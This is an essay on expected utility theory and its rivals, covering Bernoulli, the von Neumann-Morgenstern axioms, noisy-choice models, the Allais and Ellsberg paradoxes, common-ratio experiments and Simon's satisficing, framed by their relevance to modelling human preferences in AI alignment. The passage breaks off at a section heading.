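# How people decide: cognitive and philosophical alternatives to expected utility, and what they imply for modelling humans in AI alignment

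## Expected utility as a model of human choice (1738 to 1959)

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in economics, and philosophers and statisticians also use it widely. Under this theory, a person choosing between options with uncertain results should weight the value of each possible result by its probability, add these up for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Many economists also used the theory to predict what people will actually do. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed it from them. When they try to infer what people want from what they do, they usually assume that people maximise expected utility, more or less reliably. Since the 1950s, psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed many other accounts of how people decide, most of which are easiest to understand as departures from expected utility theory.

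The theory concerns practical reasoning, which is working out what to do. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, contrast it with theoretical reasoning, which is working out what to believe. Someone who studies the clouds and concludes that it will rain is reasoning theoretically; someone who then decides to take an umbrella is reasoning practically. Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning stops. Some think that it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, others that it ends in an intention, and others again that it ends in the action itself. On the ordinary picture, though, the person weighs reasons, the considerations for and against each course of action. Expected utility theory puts a sum in place of this weighing:

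EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of option A, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u is the person's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number representing how much the person values it.

Suppose a coin flip pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and a person's utility for money is its square root. The flip has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the flip's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that this person finds as good as the gamble. The flip pays $50 on average, so the person would give up as much as $25 of average winnings to avoid the risk. Economists call this risk aversion. In the theory, it comes entirely from the bend in the utility curve, since the first $25 adds as much utility for this person as the next $75.

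### Bernoulli's rule

Expected utility goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. When he published *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, in English 1954), mathematicians valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, yet Bernoulli thought the poor man would be right to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would be right to buy it at that price. The average payout is the same for both men, so it could not justify both choices. Bernoulli therefore proposed averaging the utility of the gains instead.

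A puzzle from a cousin, Nicolas Bernoulli, had prompted the paper. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The chance that the game ends on throw n is 1/2ⁿ and the payment is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats, so every possible throw adds half a ducat to the average. There are infinitely many possible throws, so the average payout is infinite. Yet Nicolas remarked that any sensible person would gladly sell Paul's place in the game for twenty ducats.

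Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to suppose that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. If wealth x grows by dx, utility grows by b·dx/x for some constant b, and adding up these small steps gives a logarithmic curve. The game is then worth exactly two ducats to Paul if he owns nothing, about three if he owns ten ducats and about six if he owns a thousand. The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached much the same idea in a letter of 1728, using the square root instead of the logarithm, and put the fair price at about 2.9 ducats.

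Bernoulli also applied his rule to a more practical case, marine insurance. A St Petersburg merchant expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost, and can insure them for 800 rubles. The premium is more than the average loss of 500 rubles, but by Bernoulli's rule the merchant should still buy the policy if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles. Anyone with more than about 14,243 rubles would benefit from selling it to him. At those levels of wealth, the contract raises expected utility for both sides, although only the insurer gains money on average.

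Bernoulli assigned utility to a person's total wealth. The coin-flip example left wealth out, as textbook examples often do. If the square-root chooser already has $100 and bases utility on total wealth, the flip's certainty equivalent rises from $25 to about $46. Bernoulli also mixed advice with description. He judged that anyone who bets at fair odds acts irrationally, and he supported his theory by saying that its results "harmonize perfectly with experience".

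### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

For two centuries the theory had few followers among economists. It needed utilities that measure amounts, and by the early twentieth century most economists wanted to work only with rankings. Rankings are not enough for gambles, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Suppose that the chance of rain is 60%, and that staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with one 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The better choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order.

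The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive those distances from preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until the lottery seems exactly as good as Bangkok for sure. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

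The method works only if the person's preferences are consistent in the sense defined by the axioms. In the notation used here, A ≽ B means that the person likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B means that the person is indifferent between them, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may themselves be lotteries.

Ordering has two parts. The person can compare any two options (completeness), and the comparisons do not run in a circle (transitivity):

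A ≽ B or B ≽ A; and if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C

Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability. Whenever B lies between A and C, some mixture of the two outer options is exactly as good as B:

if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone:

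A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0

A well-known argument for transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C can trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with what they started with but less money. People cross a busy street to pick up a $10 bill, which suggests that continuity can hold even when one of the outcomes is death, although hardly anyone would say that they would risk their life for $10.

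Independence is the most important axiom, because it makes the formula a plain weighted sum. The economist Paul Samuelson defended it in 1952 with the example of a coin toss. If two lotteries pay the same prize on tails, your choice between them makes no difference when the coin lands tails, so you may as well compare only what they pay on heads. The argument is persuasive, but many people's actual choices break the axiom, as Maurice Allais found at about the same time.

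Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem. A person's preferences among lotteries satisfy ordering, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The utilities of different people therefore cannot be compared. Two people with the same preferences among lotteries over the three holidays can be assigned the same utilities, even if one longs to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

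The theorem does not show that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, which is a question for experiment, or that they ought to, which is a question for argument. Nor does it show that anyone who satisfies the axioms has utilities in the head and averages them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry with the umbrella example calls this further claim the Reality Condition. It credits several philosophers with the objection that the same preferences also fit a description on which the person has odd beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. Bernoulli's paper contains a simpler illustration. A person can value a gamble by averaging the logarithms of the possible fortunes, or by multiplying the fortunes together and taking a root. The two procedures always rank gambles the same way, so nobody could tell from a person's choices which one the person was using, or whether the person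 was using either.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. Most decisions don't come with given probabilities, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cover such decisions, building on a sketch Frank Ramsey had written in 1926. In Savage's theory, a person chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from the person's preferences. If you would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, with the same prize for either, you consider rain more likely than heads. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy a longer list of axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, including a close relative of independence called the sure-thing principle, behaves as if maximising expected utility with a single set of subjective probabilities.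 The theory requires preferences over a very large set of imaginary acts, including some that bring the same outcome in every state.

### From reasoning to choices

As the mathematics became more rigorous, economists changed their minds about what it described. John Stuart Mill's "economic man" of 1844 was motivated by self-interest. Samuelson's work in the 1930s and 1940s replaced motives with revealed preference, under which preferring tea to coffee means taking the tea when both are on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, this approach and the new axioms moved economic modelling from reasoning to choice. Economists could now model choices without taking a view on the thinking behind them.

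If preference is simply choice, and people always end up choosing something, then their preferences are complete by definition, and the completeness axiom needs almost no further defence. But then someone who cannot compare two careers and finally picks one in despair counts as preferring it. Most philosophers regard a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view the person may have had no preference between the two careers.

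In 1948, Milton Friedman and Savage anticipated the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. In a passage that Starmer (2004) quotes in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, they replied that their hypothesis was only that people behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that accurate prediction was the only possible test of it. A theory held in this way is an as-if model, whereas a process model must also get the mental steps right. Friedman and Savage's main example was a utility curve that is concave at some levels of wealth and convex at others, so that the same person can sensibly buy both insurance and lottery tickets. As an as-if model, it does well if it fits who buys what. Herbert Simon would soon attack this disregard for the process of choosing.

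By this point there are three kinds of theory to distinguish. A descriptive theory describes how people choose, a normative theory sets the standard for judging choices, and a prescriptive theory offers guidance on what people with limited abilities should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The axioms of arithmetic determine which answers are correct, but they don't describe how a child adds, and they would make a poor lesson plan. A good lesson plan depends on both the axioms and what children can manage.

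Expected utility has served in all three roles, and writers easily shift from one to another mid-argument. Friedman and Savage did this in 1952, when they counted the intuitive appeal of the axioms as indirect evidence that people obey them. Starmer objects that someone who would not deliberately violate a principle may still not generally act in accordance with it. The inference also requires that people rarely break the principles they endorse. That is a factual claim about how the mind governs behaviour, and supporting it with a theory of the mind would mean giving up the as-if method. The objection seems right, and by the same reasoning, evidence that people violate an axiom does not by itself show that the axiom is a bad standard.

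### Choice with noise

Taken literally, the theory fails as a description almost at once, because people offered the same two options on different days do not always choose the same one. The usual repair is to make choice a matter of probability. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight, and that the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight of the options on offer. If the weight is an exponential function of utility, Luce's rule becomes

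P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

where U(c) is the utility of option c, or its expected utility if c is a gamble. This is the Boltzmann choice rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment research.

The number β is the rationality parameter. With two options and β = 1, a utility gap of 1 means that the person picks the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and at β = 5 the probability of picking the better one is above 99%. If the square-root chooser is offered a sure $30 or the coin flip for $100, the utilities are about 5.5 and 5, and at β = 1 the person takes the $30 only about 62% of the time. So the rule predicts many errors when the options are close in utility and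 few when one is far better, which is plausible.

β is meaningful only relative to the scale of utility. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. The rule also implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Adding an exact copy of the worse option to the pair with a gap of 1 therefore lowers the better option's share from 73% to 58%, although the person has been offered nothing new. In the random-utility model, an alternative popular in marketing research, the person always takes the best option, but the utilities vary randomly from one occasion to the next. For one particular distribution of this variation, the model gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann rule.

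The repair keeps the theory's core assumption that a person has a utility function, and treats errors as random deviations from the choice that maximises it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection to the rule as a description of people is that their departures from the optimum are often systematic. Under the rule, for any β above zero, a person choosing between two options takes the better one more than half the time. If someone consistently favours the worse option in a certain kind of choice, a modeller who keeps the rule can lower β, which treats the bias as carelessness, or change the utility function to fit the bias, which attributes to the person a desire that he or she may not have.

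## The Allais and Ellsberg experiments (1953 to 1961)

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two sets of questions meant to show that sensible people do not maximise expected utility. The better known set, in its usual dollar version, starts with a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of the same people now choose the chance of $5 million, reasoning that the chances are nearly equal and the prize is much larger.

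Each answer looks reasonable, but together they break the independence axiom. A layout that Leonard Savage used makes the conflict visible. Imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every gamble:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble with a 1% risk of nothing | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
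| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so under the axiom they should not affect the decision. The two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets, so someone who takes the sure million should also take the 11% chance of $1 million. Economists call the usual pair of answers the Allais paradox. They also call it the common consequence effect, because the two choices differ only in the consequence that both options share.

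### The running example

Allais's other set of questions changes the probabilities more simply. As Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) recount in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Allais suggested that a person might prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, yet prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second choice divides every chance of winning in the first by 100. People who switch from the safer to the riskier option after such a division show the common ratio effect.

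The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the effect its standard form in 1979, using hypothetical sums small enough to imagine. Their version is the running example for the theories that follow. People choose first between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's sample took the sure $3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have given both of these answers. The exact share is unknown because the raw data are lost.

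To see the contradiction, set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The two popular answers then imply:

u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000)

0.2 × u($4,000) > 0.25 × u($3,000), and so, multiplying by four, 0.8 × u($4,000) > u($3,000)

No utility function satisfies both lines. A utility curve bent enough to explain why someone takes the sure $3,000 also implies that they would take the 25% chance of $3,000, so risk aversion can't explain the two choices together. The second choice is the first with an added three-in-four chance that neither option pays anything, and under expected utility theory that shared chance should not matter. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give special weight to certainty, and built this into prospect theory.

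### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst, described a problem that, unlike Allais's, leaves some of the probabilities unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. You then choose between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow", for the same prize, and most people choose "black or yellow".

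Suppose that someone with these preferences has a probability in mind for each colour. With the same prize on every bet, the utility of money drops out and only the chances of winning matter:

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red)

No single set of probabilities fits both answers. The chance of red is exactly one in three and the chance of "black or yellow" is exactly two in three, whereas the chances of the other two bets could fall anywhere in a wide range. People probably choose as they do because they prefer bets whose odds they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

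Ellsberg's urn challenges a different part of the theory. In Allais's questions, people know the probabilities, but their usual answers show that they don't use them to average utilities. With Ellsberg's urn, as far as their usual bets reveal, people have no definite probabilities to average with. These bets violate Savage's sure-thing principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if two acts agree on what happens outside some event, only what happens within it should decide between them. A yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each choice, so it should be irrelevant, just as tickets 12 to 100 should be in Allais's questions.

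### Savage's answer

Allais tried his questions on Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, and Savage gave the usual answers, which are inconsistent with expected utility. In 1954, Savage published the most complete defence of expected utility yet written. In it, he admitted to the inconsistency and described laying the gambles out by ticket number. When he saw them that way, his preference for the larger prize at long odds no longer seemed right to him. He changed that answer, kept his preference for the sure sum, and said that he had corrected an error.

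If Savage was right about himself, the theory can be wrong about how people choose, and people can also be wrong to choose that way. The theory failed to describe his first answers, but it was still the standard he used to revise them. The table is not neutral, however. It draws attention to what the two options share on each ticket and hides the fact that one of them is certain to pay, which is what attracted people in the first place. Someone who values certainty in itself could understand the table and keep both answers. Ellsberg reported that several well-informed people kept their answers to the urn problem after thinking through the axioms, and that Savage had been one of them.

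Philosophers have since defended the people who choose this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility as a standard of rationality. There is also no settled test for telling an error from an unusual preference. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. The three methods identified different risky choices as mistakes.

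### Could the effect be noise?

Both of Savage's alternatives assume a stable pattern to explain, but an expected utility maximiser who makes random errors can also appear to show the common ratio effect. Under the Boltzmann rule, errors become more common as the gap in expected utility shrinks. Suppose a person prefers the sure $3,000 by enough to choose it 80% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, so the rule predicts that the person will choose the 25% chance of $3,000 only about 59% of the time. The person's preferences haven't changed, but the utility gap is now smaller relative to the noise.

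That explains a fall to 59%, but the share in Kahneman and Tversky's sample fell to 35%. A mixed population can explain the larger fall. In the appendix to a draft of their study, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) imagine that two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both choices and one third prefer the riskier option in both. Suppose the cautious group never errs when one option is certain but picks at random when both options are unlikely to pay out, and the other group never errs. The safer option then gets two thirds of the choices in the first case and one third in the second, so the majority choice switches even though everyone's preferences fit expected utility.

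Their formulas also show how large a gap noise alone could produce. Suppose people can err in any way that leaves them choosing their preferred option at least half the time. If 80% choose the sure $3,000, the share choosing the 25% chance of $3,000 could then be as low as 30%. Kahneman and Tversky found 35%, which is within that limit. If noise must always be at least as strong in the long-odds choice as in the choice with the sure $3,000, the limit rises to 40%, and their result falls just outside it.

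To get around the problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people for prices. In the running example, a person would state the sure sum that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then the sum that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two sums are equal. Under the common ratio effect, the second is higher, because a prize that is no longer certain must be larger to compensate. Random errors should raise answers as often as they lower them, and so cancel out over many people.

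They found no systematic effect. The appendix gives results for a $30 prize at fifteen combinations of probabilities. In six of them, significantly more people gave prices that showed the reverse of the effect than prices that showed the effect. The effect was significantly more common in only one combination, which had an 80% chance of winning, scaled down by a factor of five. Those probabilities are very close to Kahneman and Tversky's.

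### The case for counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object to both halves of this argument. The Boltzmann rule adds noise to the expected utility of a whole gamble. A person who chooses that way violates independence at almost every moment, and may even pick a gamble that offers a smaller chance of the same prize. They think letting the utilities of the prizes vary is more faithful to the theory, so that $3,000 appeals to the person more on some days than on others. Dividing the probabilities then shrinks the noise and the gap in expected utility by the same factor, so people should split in the same proportions on both choices. On that model, any real drop from 80% counts against expected utility.

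They object to prices because noise in utility may not average out when a person converts it into dollars. Suppose the square-root chooser, who values an 80% chance of $4,000 at a sure $2,560, makes errors that raise or lower the expected utility of a gamble by five units with equal probability. The average stated price is then $2,585. In the long-odds version, offsetting the same error in utility requires changing the square root of the prize by four times as much, and the average price rises to $2,960. An analyst comparing the averages would wrongly infer a common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable risk aversion and noise, an expected utility maximiser can produce any pair of average prices. Counting how many people state a higher price in the long-odds version is safer, but it can also give any result if a person's errors in the two tasks are correlated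 in certain ways.

The proof shows that prices can mislead, but not that they did. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged the problem with averages and worked out its direction. When people are risk-averse and the noise is equally strong in both tasks, this problem creates a false common ratio effect, as in the example, so it cannot explain why the team found no such effect. Other evidence gives some reason for caution about prices, however. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, found that people's most common choices reproduced the Allais pattern, while their most common prices maximised the average payout.

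Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose going back to choices and looking only at what the majority picks. If most people take the sure $3,000, most should also take the 25% chance of $3,000. Under the Boltzmann rule, noise can pull a majority towards 50% but never past it, because a quarter of a positive gap is still positive. They prove that the test is also unbiased under several other models of noise. The test treats the group as if it shared a preference, so the mixed population described above would fail it even though every member maximises expected utility. They reply that a standard loose enough to pass that population would pass almost any other. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which people chose according to prospect theory. The loose standard rejected expected utility in 3 of them, and the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

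Studying one person at a time avoids the issue. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make 18 choices eleven times each and recorded how long they took. People are usually quicker when one option is clearly better. Suppose that, across the repetitions, a person has chosen one option at least as often as the other by every point in time after the choice appears. Then any model in a very wide class that fits the data must rank that option at least as high. This condition settled the person's preference in almost 90% of cases. Both of Allais's effects appeared often among these preferences, so noise does not explain the effects in the students who showed them.

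### Stakes and probabilities

Estimates of how common the effect is depend on the test and the data. Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles. They ran a statistical test on the number of people who switched in each direction, and found the effect in 59% of designs, the reverse in 10% and neither in the rest. Echenique and Tserenjigmid used a majority test that is harder to pass, and 41% of the same designs show the effect under it, while 7% show the reverse. The majority test gives 10% for the effect and 10% for the reverse in the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected alongside their prices.

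Much of the difference comes from the sums on offer. When McGranaghan and colleagues offered a choice between a sure $8 and an 80% chance of $30, about 10% of people took the $8. When they divided both probabilities by five, about 15% chose the 20% chance of $8 over the 16% chance of $30. Most people preferred the $30 gamble both times, so the majority preference did not reverse. With $20 in place of $8, the shares were 65% and 41%, a clear common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities for a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory. They found a reversal in only 383, always where the sure sum was within a fifth of the gamble's average payout. Earlier experimenters had mostly chosen such sums, which was a sensible way to show that the effect exists but makes their results a misleading guide to how often it occurs.

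The choice of sums can explain why the effect was rare in the 2024 data, but not why the reverse was equally common, since the imaginary chooser never showed the reverse. The choice shares in the 2022 appendix suggest that the direction tends to vary with the gamble's chance of winning. McGranaghan and colleagues ran 120 pairs of choices, of which twelve pass the majority test for the effect and twelve pass it for the reverse. The gamble offered against the sure sum had an 80% or 90% chance of winning in eleven of the twelve pairs with the effect, and a chance of 50% or less in eleven of the twelve with the reverse.

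A larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on the common ratio itself. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) gave 2,102 people both pricing tasks and choices over twenty combinations of probabilities. This time, prices and choices agreed. The effect appeared near Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, grew as the chances were scaled down further, and vanished when the long-odds choice kept at least half of the original chances. The chance of winning the larger prize made little difference to this effect, but it mattered a great deal in Allais's million-dollar problem, where the usual pattern was mild when that chance was high and strongly reversed when it was low.

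McGranaghan and colleagues still deny that the common ratio effect is systematic, because its size and direction depend on the numbers used. Their opponents mostly aim to show that the effect is real for some numbers, and the two sides now nearly agree about the running example. Of the 143 earlier designs, 48 used exactly the same probabilities as the running example. In those designs, the people who switched in the expected direction outnumbered the others by 30 percentage points of the sample, compared with 19 points in the remaining designs. A descriptive theory therefore has to explain both why the popular answers to the running example occur and why they disappear at other probabilities. The leading alternatives to expected utility, as economists usually specify them, instead predict the effect at every combination of numbers.

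## Bounded rationality and satisficing (from 1955)

Allais and Ellsberg tested whether people's choices fit expected utility theory. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who moved into economics, psychology and computing, asked whether anyone could carry out the calculations it requires. His doubts began in 1934–35 with a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that the two sides agreed about the aims of the programme but quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervisors. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money between the two until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. They couldn't, because nobody knew how much good a dollar did in either. Instead, each administrator judged the budget by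 a narrower goal. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place for supervised play.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out what a person must do to choose as the standard theory describes. They must know every available option, what each could lead to and how probable each result is, and rank all the results on a single scale of utility. They must then work out which option is best, which the theory assumes takes no time or effort. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, or that they could. He allowed that the unconscious mind might be better at them than the conscious one, but saw no reason to assume so.

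Simon used chess to show how hard it is to find the best option. In the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences for the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, and a player who wants the best move would have to compare them all. In two positions, Simon instead picked a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them spoiled it. He needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences. Simon's programme, which became known as bounded rationality, was to describe sensible behaviour by people with limited information, time and computing power.

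### The satisficing procedure

Simon's main simplification was to replace the utility scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Simon took the name for this boundary, the aspiration level, from psychology. He called the resulting way of choosing satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". As an algorithm, it runs as follows:

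1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that meets the level, and stop.
4. If satisfactory options turn up easily, raise the level for future choices. If they prove hard to find, lower it and go on.

The last step keeps the procedure workable. Without it, a person would search forever if they aimed too high and accept almost anything if they aimed too low. Simon thought that people also differ in persistence. When nothing satisfactory turns up, some lower their standards and others look for new options. He gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

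One objection is that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 for the house than $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more. He added that two values can be a fair approximation if extra money matters little once the price is high enough.

Under the 1955 rule for gambles, an option is satisfactory only if every outcome it could lead to is satisfactory. In the running example, someone who aspires to $3,000 takes the sure $3,000, as most people do, because the 80% chance of $4,000 might pay nothing. But a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000 might both pay nothing, so the rule gives no answer until the person lowers the aspiration level to zero, which makes both options satisfactory. A looser rule would be to take the option more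 likely to reach the aspiration level. With a level of $3,000, this favours the safer option in both choices, and with a level of $4,000 it favours the riskier one in both. So neither rule explains the common ratio effect. Satisficing is mainly a theory of search, and it explains little about how people weigh odds they already know.

### Simple needs and several goals

In a 1956 companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon asked how simple a chooser could be and still survive. He imagined an animal in a branching maze with food at a few scattered points. It can see only a few moves ahead, wanders at random until food comes into view, and then goes straight to it. Suppose one point in a thousand has food and each step brings a hundred new points into view. Each step then has a nearly 10% chance of revealing food. An animal that can take a hundred steps without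 eating would fail to see food in time only about once in 20,000 searches. It needs no utility function, and it has time left over to look for water or a mate. In his autobiography, Simon compared this with the theory of natural selection, which predicts only that survivors will be fitter than their losing competitors (quoted in Collins 2012, *Simon's Models of My Life*).

People often have several goals with no common unit. Simon's example was someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Expected utility theory requires an exchange rate between these goals. Simon instead gave each goal its own aspiration level and called a job satisfactory if it met all of them:

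Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i

where Vᵢ is how well the job does on goal i and kᵢ is the level set for it. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, developed the idea into aspiration adaptation theory, in which a person adjusts the levels one at a time as it becomes clear what is feasible.

Suppose job A pays $62,000 with a 55-minute commute, B pays $57,000 with 30 minutes, and C pays $51,000 with 15 minutes. A job seeker can choose among them without deciding how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth. One job seeker starts by asking for at least $50,000 and at most 40 minutes, which B and C both offer. Salary is the more urgent goal, so the job seeker raises the minimum to $55,000, which B still meets. No job paying $60,000 is close enough, so the minimum stays at $55,000. The job seeker then lowers the commute limit to 30 minutes, which B meets, and tries 20, but no job paying $55,000 or more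 is that close. The job seeker takes B. Someone with the same starting levels who put the commute first would take C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Selten did not at first intend this to describe what goes on in people's minds. It also describes a similar method in machine learning, where an engineer may choose the most accurate classifier among those that stay within set limits on false positives and running time.

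### Is satisficing just maximising with search costs?

Many economists regard satisficing as utility maximisation by someone who takes the cost of searching into account. George Stigler gave this view its standard form in 1961, with a model of a person shopping for a used car. A small example shows how far the view is true. Suppose offers for an item are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the seller pays 2 to see each one. If the seller's aspiration level is 80, one offer in five is good enough, so the search takes five offers on average and costs 10. The accepted offer is between 80 and 100 and averages 90, which leaves 80 after costs. The table compares this rule with others.

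| Rule | Average number of looks | Average offer taken | Net of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer of 60 or more | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| Take the first offer of 80 or more | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Take the first offer of 90 or more | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| Take the first offer of 95 or more | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| Look at 6 offers and take the best | 6 | 85.7 | 73.7 |
| Look at 20 offers and take the best | 20 | 95.2 | 55.2 |

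Examining 20 offers finds a better one than the satisficer usually gets, but the extra searching cancels the gain. If the number of offers to examine is fixed in advance, six is best. Even that does worse than an aspiration level of 80, because the searcher has to continue after seeing a 97 and sometimes has to stop when every offer so far has been poor.

A maximiser would find the best level by asking when one more look stops being worth its cost. Someone holding an offer of r has a chance of (100 − r)/100 of seeing a better one next time, and a better one will improve on r by (100 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives the expected gain from another look, and the maximiser stops when this equals the cost:

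(100 − r)²/200 = 2, so (100 − r)² = 400 and r = 80

The satisficer with a level of 80 and the maximiser therefore take the same offers. In the appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon derived the general result that the best acceptance price for a house on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and continuing to search in the best way. This is why 80 is both the level and the net result.

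If expected utility is only an as-if model, the objection succeeds in this case. But the maximiser needed to know the cost of a look and the whole distribution of offers, and Simon replied that "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". A seller without this information will start with a high price, watch the offers that come in and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations".

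The example suggests that this can work well. Suppose refused offers are lost, and a seller starts with a level of 95 and lowers it by 5 after every refusal. This seller nets about 76 on average, without using the distribution of offers or the search cost. If offers ran only from 0 to 60, the same seller would still eventually sell, while someone who held out for 80 would search for ever. Starting at 95 does require some idea of what a high offer is. In his Nobel lecture, Simon conceded that choice with adjustable levels might, in the long run, become equivalent to optimal choice with search costs, but he thought it more important that people could actually carry out the procedure.

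### The regress

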